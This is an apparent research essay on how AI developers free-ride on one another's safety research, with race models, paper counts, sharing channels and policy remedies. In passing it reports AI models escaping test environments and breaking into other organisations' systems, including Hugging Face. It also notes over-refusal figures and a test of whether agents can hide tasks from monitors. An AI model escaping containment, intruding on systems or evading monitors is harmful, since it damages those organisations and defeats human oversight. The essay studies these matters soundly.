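No published model seems to combine a capability race with free-riding on shared safety findings, though some work comes close. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms choose their own safety spending but don't share what they learn. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) studies how compute prices and subsidies affect safety in a race. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a common fund that would speed up safety learning, but leaves out each firm's own decision about research. Tsoy models underinvestment in safety that benefits others,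 but in a supply chain rather than a race.

A rough extension of Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that a race would make free-riding worse. The extension keeps α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3, and assumes that both firms are racing and that danger rises by 3 per unit of distance above the threshold. Raising the speed of safety progress from 0.5 to 0.6 would then increase each firm's value by about 3.4 percent. But a firm would have to move researchers and computing power from capability to safety to achieve this, and so would fall back a little in the race.

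A firm that falls back alone loses about 2 percent of its profit for every 0.01 units of capability, so it would give up at most about 0.017 units to do the safety work. If both firms fell back equally, each would lose only about 1 percent per 0.01 units, since neither would lose ground to the other. Each could then give up about 0.033 units without being worse off, or 0.066 units between them. A firm deciding alone would give up about a quarter of what the two would give up together. Ordinary free-riding accounts for a factor of two in this gap, since the firm ignores its rival's gain, and the race accounts for another factor of two, since doing the work lets the rival get ahead.

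The extension assumes that racing doesn't itself slow the growth of safety knowledge, which may be too optimistic. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that developers who go twice as fast have half as long to do safety research with the AI systems at each level of capability before more capable ones replace them. But the more capable systems may be better at that research.

A developer would have more reason to fund shared safety research if it expected the results to end the race. Suppose the danger is again constant at 0.45. When safety advances at a speed of 0.5, racing is the only equilibrium and is worth about 0.408 to each firm. At a speed of 0.6, pacing also becomes an equilibrium, worth about 0.417. But racing remains an equilibrium and is still worth 0.408, because firms that stay above the threshold gain nothing when the threshold rises faster. Whether the research was worth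 funding then depends on whether the rival slows down.

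## Who does the safety work now, and what can others see of it?

Outsiders can't see how much an AI company spends on safety research. For example, no leading developer seems to publish the share of its computing power that goes into safety, although Gan's model of a race depends on that share. Counts of papers and staff are the best available measures of who does the work, but they give different answers.

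### Papers, people and tools

The newest count of safety papers by company is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The count includes papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI, such as work on interpretability or tests for dangerous capabilities, but excludes model cards and capabilities research. Zach Stein-Perlman, of the AI Lab Watch project, compiled the list of papers up to July 2025, and the institute's staff extended it through May 2026.

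| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 | 127 |

Three companies published 114 of the 127 papers, or 90 percent. The work is concentrated, but not in a single hub as the law of the few predicts when links are expensive, and the leader keeps changing. Google DeepMind published 59 percent of the papers in 2023, OpenAI was narrowly ahead in 2024, and Anthropic published nearly half in 2025. (An older count, limited to the same three companies, found 80 papers on safe AI development between January 2022 and July 2024. That is about 2.6 a month, close to the 2.3 a month in the newer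 count for 2023 and 2024.)

A company with a zero in the table may still have produced safety findings. xAI's change to the grading of a public honesty test is a finding that others can use, but it doesn't count because xAI described it in a model card. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it has more than ten technical staff working on the immediate safety of its products. DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also let anyone download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of their models. Outside researchers can therefore study those models more closely than Claude or GPT, which helps safety research but doesn't add to any company's count of papers.

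Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. She counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises her column. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

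OpenAI had more than half of the safety staff but published the fewest papers of the three leading companies. In 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together published nearly four times as many papers per safety employee as OpenAI did. OpenAI may share less of its work, but there are other possible reasons. The headcount has no clear definition of safety work, so a company that gives more jobs a safety title will seem to employ more safety researchers. OpenAI also has teams that test for dangerous capabilities, and much of what they find probably appears in the documents OpenAI publishes with each new model, which the paper count excludes.

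Developers can also use safety research from outside the industry, and there is far more of it. Of about 2,300 safety papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, Google DeepMind had an author on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together that is roughly a tenth of the papers, so a company that does little safety research may be relying on universities more than on its rivals. Anthropic ranks last of the three by this count instead of first, partly because it publishes a lot of its safety work on its own blogs.

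Some developers pay for that outside research. The Future of Life Institute lists a $7.5 million commitment from OpenAI to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. It also lists a Google DeepMind fund that gives out $5 million to $15 million a year, and a programme in which Anthropic pays and mentors researchers for four months. It found no safety grant programme at any of the other six companies. So spending on outside research, like the papers, is concentrated in these three companies.

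They have also released most of the tools that appear in other developers' reports. Besides Petri and Agentic Misalignment, Anthropic has released SHADE-Arena, which tests whether an AI agent can carry out a hidden task while another model watches it. OpenAI has released its tests of how well a model's written reasoning reveals what the model is doing. Nobody publishes a record of which rivals use these tools, so outsiders learn that a rival uses one only when the rival mentions it, as Meta did with Agentic Misalignment.

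All these totals combine different kinds of safety work, and free-riding can occur separately in each. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) sorted 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by topic. It found that research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing. If each company did one kind of work and relied on the others for the rest, we would expect their research to cover different topics. But alignment is a broad category, and the companies could still be dividing up the work within it.

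### What each developer can see

The observation network among AI developers is several networks laid on top of one another, each carrying different information to different companies.

| Channel | Who can see it | What they can see | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, system cards and released tools | Anyone | Whatever the developer chooses to publish | Often long after the work |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six member companies | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Continuing since March 2025 |
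| Anthropic and OpenAI's joint exercise | The two companies, then anyone | How public models behave on a rival's tests | Tests in June and July 2025, results in August |
| Incident reports | Anyone | What went wrong | After the incident |
| Outside assessors | The assessors and their host, then anyone in part | Internal models, code and training records | During the work, with public reports later |
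| White House accord meetings | Six signatories | Standards and best practices | Regular meetings promised in September 2026 |

Everyone can read published safety research, including developers that publish nothing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had begun to share more unfinished safety research, partly through a blog it launched in December 2025. This helps rivals, who get the results sooner and learn what OpenAI is working on before they start the same project.

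The six members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director, Meserole (2026). The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information that the members agreed to share: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as a group trying to break into a developer's systems; and signs that a model could do large-scale harm, for example by helping to build a biological weapon.

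The agreement covers dangers more clearly than remedies, so a new training method that makes models more honest might fall outside it. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from a year later, mentions members had exchanged improved safety protocols as well as collections of jailbreaks. Since the exchanges are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether all six members contribute or one supplies nearly everything.

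Members have also used the Forum to protect their business. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies share signs that a rival is training its model on their models' outputs. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of free-riding in this way, though on capabilities rather than safety findings. Cooperating against copying is easy because each member gains from it without helping another member take its customers. This cooperation doesn't show that members would share a safety method that customers would pay for.

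The Forum resembles the club in the earlier example, which kept its findings private and left all the work to an outsider. But the developers outside the Forum publish hardly any safety papers. Unlike that outsider, they can read everything the members publish, and they may also care less about the risks.

The joint exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI gave each company only a limited view of the other. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested publicly available OpenAI models with some of the surrounding safety filters relaxed. They couldn't run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and they left out o3-pro because it didn't work with their tools. Neither company needed to learn how the other trained its models or how much it spent on making them safe.

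The results still gave each company something to work on. Bowman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests, while o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3 and declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in a test of false statements. OpenAI also said it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found. If so, the exercise confirmed OpenAI's priorities without saving it much research. The unusual scenarios, such as tests of whether a model reports wrongdoing to outsiders, may have been more useful, because OpenAI said they checked its models in situations beyond its usual tests.

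**Incident reports** are free to rivals and can be useful straight away. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed tests in which models escaped the environment meant to contain them. A developer that reads such a report can check whether its own test environments have the same weakness. But it sees only the incidents that the rival noticed and chose to report. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

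**Outside assessors** can see much more than rivals can. In early 2026, the nonprofit METR examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company let METR use its most capable internal models. METR also reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match changes discussed in the review (METR, 2026). An assessor can thus improve what everyone else reads, even when much of what it sees stays private.

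In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had such access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

The terms of an outside evaluator's access determine how much other developers can learn from its work. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo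 can say so.

An earlier trial, in the summer of 2026, was more restrictive. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got only a broad summary. Companies worry that assessors could carry their secrets to rivals, and both researchers had to use devices that never left the premises.

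Critics think the newer arrangement is still too narrow, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

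METR has worked with four competing developers, but it can pass on only what its agreements allow. Its position resembles that of Galeotti and Goyal's connectors, which link those who do the work with everyone else, except that their connectors pass on everything they learn. A developer won't get a rival's unpublished safety method through METR, but it might learn from a public report that the rival's monitoring has a certain weakness, and then look for the same weakness in its own.

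**The White House accord** is the newest and least certain channel. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia promised to maintain internal controls, hire outside auditors and meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord isn't legally binding. It includes xAI, which isn't a member of the Forum, but not the Chinese developers or Mistral. According to Business Standard, it sets no common testing method, so the companies would have to work one out. They could agree on what every developer should test for without showing one another how to fix the problems they find.

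OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a more permanent arrangement, a joint standards body. OpenAI confirmed the plan in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), and ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that it may launch by early 2027. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the accord but has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

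Breakthroughs also tend to spread informally, according to a former member of OpenAI's technical staff. This probably helps a developer in China or France much less than it helps companies whose researchers live near one another and know one another.

### What developers hold back

Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that companies, including Anthropic, never publish a significant part of their work on testing alignment, or publish it only after long delays. They gave the resulting blind spots as one reason for the exercise with OpenAI. Researchers at Anthropic have said they are generally free to publish, but that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

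In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former researchers said the company had become especially careful about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rival models. The concern about looking less safe would apply to reports of failures in Gemini, although the six-month rule wasn't specifically about safety research.

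Former OpenAI employees give different accounts of how open the company has been about its safety research. Calvin French-Owen wrote in July 2025 that much of it remained unpublished. A former policy researcher said that getting approval to publish had become harder over several years, especially for work that described a problem without offering a solution. But another former employee recalled that the now-disbanded Superalignment team could mostly publish what it wanted. These are a few people's recollections, and some predate the company's decision to share more unfinished work.

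Companies probably leave most of their unpublished safety work inside for ordinary reasons, and none of this shows that they hold research back to gain an advantage. Writing a paper takes weeks that a researcher could spend on the next experiment, and many results are small improvements not worth writing up. A detailed description of a jailbreak can help attackers as well as rival safety teams. A company may also keep a test private so that the test doesn't end up in training data and stop working.

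The strongest evidence that companies withhold safety information for competitive reasons is still Sandhaus and colleagues' 2025 study of self-driving car companies and their crash data. There seems to be no similar study of AI developers. The evidence on AI developers shows that some safety research stays unpublished, but not how much of it rivals could have used or how often competition was the reason.

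### When one developer borrows from another

If safety efforts are substitutes, a developer that adopts a rival's method should do less work of that kind itself. Several developers have borrowed from rivals, but nobody seems to have measured whether they then did less of their own work.

Meta's use of Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment test on Muse Spark is the best-documented case. By the institute's count, Meta published one safety paper in 2025 and three in the first five months of 2026, so its total output didn't fall. But some of those papers probably came from work that began before the model was ready, and they may be about other topics. Whether Meta was free-riding depends on whether it would have built a similar test if none had been available. Even if it would have, using Anthropic's was surely the better choice, and Meta could have moved the staff this freed to other safety work.

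Developers have also copied one another's safety policies. In 2023, Anthropic published a framework that tied its safety precautions to the capabilities of its models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published their own. Copying a framework saves a company some thinking but gives it more work, because it has to test its own models against the limits it sets. In this case, one developer's effort probably encouraged others to do more.

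The events of 2026 could also be examples of strategic complements. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, there was a wave of admissions about similar incidents, according to ITPro. Anthropic promised to let assessors in, and OpenAI later made a similar promise. But the companies were also responding to the same public alarm and political pressure, and each might have done the same thing without the others.

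When safety efforts are complements, a company may also do less because its rivals do less. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, and some of them made a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's current policy also allows it to consider how risky its systems are compared with those of other developers. These companies have left themselves room to relax if their rivals are careless, as developers do in models of a race, whereas a free-rider would relax because its rivals were careful.

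### Free-riding and its lookalikes

A company that publishes few safety findings may be free-riding, but it may also be small, unconcerned about the risks, secretive, or too busy to write papers. Each explanation also predicts something other than a low number of published findings.

| Why a company publishes little | What else one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| It free-rides | It uses rivals' findings, and does more work if it loses access to them |
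| It is small | Its effort grows with its budget, whatever rivals publish |
| It isn't worried about the risk | It does little work and also makes little use of rivals' findings |
| It is secretive | It has many safety staff and many results that it won't share |
| It doesn't get round to publishing | It has unpublished results but will share them when asked |

No existing data set separates these explanations. Doing so would require knowing what each company spends on each kind of safety work, which findings it uses, and how its spending changed when it gained or lost access to a rival's work. Only small parts of this information are public.

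The institute's grades for risk assessment count against the simplest version of free-riding. In the basic model, a developer that can use everyone's findings is as well supplied with them as the developers that produce them. If this held for AI companies, those that publish little should be about as careful as the rest. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each get a C+, Meta gets a D+, xAI gets a D−, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai each get an F. These grades cover testing, outside review and rewards for reporting flaws, not published research.

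So the companies that publish least don't seem to be making full use of what the others publish. They may not care enough, or they may lack the expertise, as the theory of absorptive capacity suggests. The grades could also mislead, because graders can't distinguish a company that runs every public test but reports nothing from one that runs none. The institute describes Mistral's leaders as playing down the most serious risks, which fits low concern better than free-riding. Meta and xAI are more plausible free-riders, because both publish little and have used tests that others built. But if they rely little on those tests, calling them free-riders would explain little about how they behave.

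The yearly counts allow a rough test of whether one company's research displaces another's. Anthropic published nine more papers in 2025 than in 2024, and the other companies together published eight fewer, so the total rose by only one. Taken alone, this looks much like the one-for-one displacement in the basic model.

The pattern didn't last into 2026. In the first five months, Anthropic published at a rate of about 19 papers a year, nearly the same as in 2025, while the other companies' rate rose from 21 a year to about 38. If Anthropic's output had been holding theirs down, their rate should have stayed low. But there are so few papers that a single conference deadline could explain much of the change in either period, and the people compiling the list also changed in mid-2025.

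A better test would use a change at one company that was unrelated to the other companies or to the level of danger. The reported change to Google DeepMind's publication rules is the closest public example. If other developers relied on its safety research and the rules delayed its publication, they should have done more of their own. Anthropic did publish more in 2025, but OpenAI went from 12 papers to nine and Meta from five to one. Google DeepMind's own count fell only from 11 to nine, which may be too small a drop for anyone to notice. Much of the work that rivals published in 2025 would also have started before the rules changed.

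Assessors inside several companies could one day supply some of the missing data, since they can see unpublished results and speak to at least some of the staff. But the assessments OpenAI has announced are meant to find out whether its models are safe and its safeguards work. None of the four organisations will examine why OpenAI does some safety research itself and leaves other work to its competitors.

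## Which arrangements would raise effort without ending disclosure?

Nobody knows how much AI developers rely on one another's safety work, but the models show what an arrangement would have to change. A developer ignores what its findings are worth to the others, so someone has to lower the cost of its effort, do the work in its place or give it something in return. The findings also have to stay available, or developers will go back to duplicating one another's work.

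### Money that buys no extra research

Giving developers money may not produce more safety research. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) proved a neutrality theorem about people who pay for a public good out of limited budgets. If money moves between contributors, and nobody loses more than they were contributing, the total supply stays the same.

Suppose four developers have 10 units of money each and can use all of one another's findings. Each developer's payoff is the money it keeps multiplied by the total that all four spend on safety. A developer that contributes does best when the money it keeps equals that total, so each spends 2 and keeps 8, and the total is 8. If a government moves 1 unit from developer B to developer A, A spends 3 and B spends 1. Both still keep 8, and the total is still 8.

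Public research can run into the same problem. If the government takes 1 unit from each developer and spends the 4 units on its own safety research, each developer cuts its spending from 2 to 1, and the total is again 8. If other taxpayers supply the 4 units, the total rises only to 8.8, because the developers cut their own research by 3.2.

A large enough public programme raises total research, because developers can't cut their own research below zero. If taxpayers other than the developers pay for 12 units of research, the developers do none and the total is 12.

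The theorem doesn't apply to subsidies that lower the price of research. In the running example, the four developers supply a total of one unit of effort without a subsidy. A subsidy that covers half the cost of every unit raises the total to 4, and one that covers three quarters raises it to 16, the best total for the four together.

The funder can protect disclosure by paying only for published work. When the developers in the earlier example competed, each lost 0.3 in business for every unit it published, so they all kept their work secret. Any subsidy above 0.3 per published unit makes publishing worthwhile, and a subsidy of 0.8 also raises total effort to 4.

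The main objection to a subsidy is that developers would relabel product work as safety research, or publish findings of little use. A funder could reduce this problem by holding back part of the payment until other developers have used the finding. Even a well-designed subsidy leaves developers free to choose how fast they develop AI, and they may respond to safer methods by racing faster.

### Whom to fund

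Neutrality depends on everyone being able to use everyone else's contributions. Allouch (2015), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods on Networks*, extended the analysis to people who can use only their neighbours' contributions and found that neutrality generally fails there.

A line of three developers, A–B–C, shows why. The payoffs are as before, but B has 13 units of money and the others have 9 each. A and C spend 2.5 each and B spends 4, for a total of 9. If 1 unit of money moves from A to B, B spends 1.5 more and A spends 1.25 less. C also spends 0.75 less, because it can use B's extra work and never had access to A's. Total effort falls to 8.5, so a funder that judged the transfer by total effort would miss that A and C can each use more findings than before.

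In the star network, the size of a grant matters as well as who receives it. The next table uses the payoffs of the running example and starts from the stable equilibrium, in which the three outer developers each do one unit of work. Joint welfare counts the cost of all the work, including the work the grant pays for.

| The grant pays for | Total effort | Findings each can use | Developers' joint welfare | Joint welfare with the public |
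|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | Hub 3, others 1 | 6.46 | 15.9 |
| 1 unit by the hub | 1 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 units by the hub | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |
| 4 units by one outer developer | 6 | Hub 6, funded developer 4, others 1 | 6.9 | 19.8 |

A small grant to the hub makes the outer developers stop their safety work, which leaves the public slightly worse off. A large grant does the most good when it goes to the hub, because all four developers can use the results. A one-unit grant to an outer developer changes nothing, because the developer stops paying for the unit of work it was already doing.

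Funding an isolated developer may be the best way to get safeguards applied, even though it does little to spread findings. If safety depends on the least careful developer, more research at the hub helps only if that developer uses it. Such grants might reward carelessness. Funders could reduce that risk by giving tools and expert help instead of cash, because these are of little use to a developer that doesn't apply the safeguard.

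### Effort in return for effort

Developers could also raise one another's effort without outside money if each agreed to do more provided the others did too. Elliott and Golub (2019), in *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, worked out when such a bargain can benefit everyone. Their main example is three towns that pollute one another's air and water, but the mathematics also fits developers that can use one another's findings.

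Their method starts with a benefits matrix, a table of what each player gains from a little more effort by each of the others. It measures each gain by the extra effort the player would be willing to make in return. If its largest eigenvalue is above 1, there is a way for all the players to raise their effort and get back more than they put in. If it is exactly 1, no change can help one player without hurting another.

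With two developers, the largest eigenvalue is the square root of the product of the two entries. Suppose A and B have the payoffs of the running example and together do *E* units. One more unit by A is worth 1/√*E* to each of them. Since A also benefits, the unit's net cost to A is 1 − 1/√*E*. Dividing the gain by the net cost gives the same entry for both developers:

1/(√*E* − 1)

When *E* is 2.25, the entry is 2, so if both developers raise their effort by the same small amount, each gets back twice its net cost. At *E* = 4 the entry falls to 1, and further matching increases bring no gain. Without a bargain, the two developers would supply one unit in total, and each would net 1.5 if they split it equally. With the bargain, each supplies 2 units and nets 2.

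Unequal developers can bargain too. Suppose a unit of B's effort is worth 0.5 to A, while a unit of A's effort is worth 3 to B, each measured against the recipient's own net cost. Both can gain because the product, 1.5, is greater than 1. A will want more than 2 units from B for each unit it does, and B will agree to anything less than 3. If B's effort were worth only 0.3 to A, the product would be 0.9. A would then want more than 3.3 units, and B would refuse. So a developer with excellent safety research may have little to gain from a deal with one whose research it can't use, even if the second developer would benefit greatly.

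Elliott and Golub call a player essential if no arrangement without it can benefit everyone. In one of their examples, the essential player is the one whose effort helps others least, because every chain of favours that returns to its starting point includes that player. In the four-developer example, the eigenvalue at a total of 9 units is 1.5, so all four can gain by doing more. If one leaves, the eigenvalue for the other three is exactly 1, and they have no reason to go beyond 9.

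Each developer would still prefer to be the one that leaves. If all four take part, each does 4 units and nets 4. If three do 3 units each and publish the results, the fourth does nothing and nets 6. The three can't credibly threaten to call off the deal unless everyone joins, because each nets 3 by going ahead and would get only 1.75 from an equal split without a deal.

They could instead withhold findings from the fourth developer, but it would gain from joining only if, as an outsider, it could use fewer than 4 of their 9 units. Withholding that much would largely end disclosure. It might be better to publish the findings and reserve other benefits for members, such as help with applying a method or access to shared computing power.

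Members also need to know whether the others are keeping their promises. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log how they use their computing power and submit the logs to audits. They think their basic method could be cheated, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. In their example, capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of computing power, so the plan limits speed directly, unlike an agreement that only sets a minimum for safety effort.

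### Joint funds and minimum spending

Developers could avoid checking one another's effort by funding a joint research body. If the four split the cost of every unit equally, each wants the body to do 16 units, because 1/√*E* equals 1/4 at that level.

Splitting the cost equally causes disputes when developers value safety differently. The three developers in the earlier comparison value it at 3, 2 and 1. If each pays a third, they want 81, 36 and 9 units respectively. If they pay in proportion to what they gain (a half, a third and a sixth), all three want 36, which is also the best total for them jointly. Economists call these personal prices Lindahl prices, and Elliott and Golub show that such prices also lead to efficient effort in networks.

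Each developer would have a reason to understate how much it values safety in order to pay less. The body could instead base its charges on revenue or computing power, which auditors can check, although these are only rough measures of what a developer gains. The Frontier Model Forum already runs an AI Safety Fund for independent research, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. One test of any such fund, suggested by the neutrality theorem, is whether its members have cut their own safety research by as much as they paid in.

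A government could instead require a minimum level of safety spending. In the four-developer example, a minimum of 4 units each produces the ideal total of 16. But the rule works only if the developers publish. If they keep their findings secret, each benefits only from its own 4 units, which are worth exactly what they cost, so joint welfare is zero, lower than if each had done one unit in secret.

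Whether more safety effort slows capability progress depends on where the resources come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but taking it from capability research delays them. The delay gives safety researchers more time but prolongs the dangerous period at each level of capability.

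In Gan's main case, shifting computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. That is within one point of the best rule he tested that also slows capability research. The result depends on a regulator controlling how laboratories divide their computing power. If a rule set only the safety share, laboratories could still take the rest from customers to speed up capability research, as they did in his earlier model of a race. Gan also describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project that closes some of these gaps by combining minimum shares for customers and for transparent safety research with a monthly ceiling on risk.

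### Making someone pay for accidents

Liability gives a developer a reason to consider harm to the public, but not the value of its findings to rivals. Suppose liability doubles what each of the four developers gains from safety. Total effort then rises from 1 to 4, but the best total, counting everyone's gains, is 64.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a November 2026 essay that AI needs regulation as well as liability. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that liability isn't enough on its own. One reason is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns. Liability may also discourage disclosure if developers fear that plaintiffs will use their reports of failures against them.

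An insurer could raise effort more than liability does, because it can gain from research that helps several of its customers. If one insurer bore all the accident losses of the four developers, it would count the benefit to all four and pay for 16 units of safety research. If two competing insurers covered two developers each, each insurer would count only the benefit to its own two, and the total would be 4 units. With a separate insurer for each developer, the total would fall back to 1.

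This fits the recommendation in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company. He favours a single specialised insurer for the major developers, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, to cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the law requires developers to buy cover, and he would bar them from meeting that requirement through an insurer that covers only its owner.

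Insurance can also make people less careful, since someone else pays for their accidents. Critics have found insurers that charged too little to win customers, and others that encouraged policyholders to treat safety requirements as a formality or hide information. A single mutual insurer would have no competitor to undercut, and its members would have a reason to watch one another because they would share the losses. They would have less reason to share findings with outsiders, so a government that required the insurance might also have to require publication. The insurer could charge more for a hasty release, but a developer willing to pay could still go faster.

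### What competitors may agree on

Several of these arrangements require competitors to cooperate, which antitrust law restricts. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

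An agreement to share a safety test is therefore legally very different from an agreement to slow down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a joint promise to slow capability development with joint investment in safety research by companies that still set their own timelines. A court could treat the promise to slow down as a restriction of output, and its safety purpose probably wouldn't justify it then.

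| What developers agree on | What it could change | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing tests, methods and incident reports | Which findings each can use | Low if they leave out prices, release dates and product plans |
| Paying for research together | Total safety effort | Usually low, and existing law offers some protection |
| A minimum of safety spending for each | Total safety effort | Uncertain, and higher if it also cuts what they sell |
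| Pausing or slowing together | Speed | High |

The entry on minimum spending is an inference from these principles, since no court seems to have considered such an agreement. The September 2026 accord raises a similar question about common standards, because they could specify either how to test a model or when a company may release it.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* examines four ways of arranging a pause when a model turns out to be dangerous. A developer that pauses on its own faces little legal risk because it has made no agreement. Developers that sign a contract to pause together face considerable risk. They have a somewhat better defence if they appoint a shared auditor whose warning about one developer's model would oblige all of them to stop. If a law requires the pause, complying with it doesn't violate antitrust law.

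The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives research collaborations some protection from antitrust liability. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures, and it lets participants that notify the government limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. It covers joint research and the exchange of research results, but excludes agreements that restrict output or divide a market.

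Lawyers have proposed clearer safe harbours, meaning conditions under which companies know they won't be breaking the law. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests extending the research law to temporary pauses with specific safety triggers, and adding an exemption, modelled on a 2015 law about cyber threats, for sharing information about AI risks. The government could act without Congress by issuing new guidelines. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their old ones in December 2024 and were working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

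Guidelines would not stop private lawsuits, however. Openness offers some protection, because competitors can't easily complain that a group has shut them out of findings anyone can read.

### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

A lawsuit in September 2026 illustrated the legal risk. On the 12th, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow capabilities development so that safety research could catch up. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok) and Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued all four companies, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

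The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself but object to the companies agreeing to do so together, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Much of the case may therefore depend on whether public statements of support amount to an agreement. In the race models, though, slowing down alone is the option a developer has least reason to choose, because it lets rivals get ahead.

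Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies could talk about safety without one. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, distrusted companies that sought both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, raised a similar objection.

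Other current and former officials doubt that safety work needs an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, saying the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The division's current head invited AI companies to bring him specific concerns and alluded to a 2014 government statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. It is a useful precedent for sharing a jailbreak or a test, but it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the timing of their releases.

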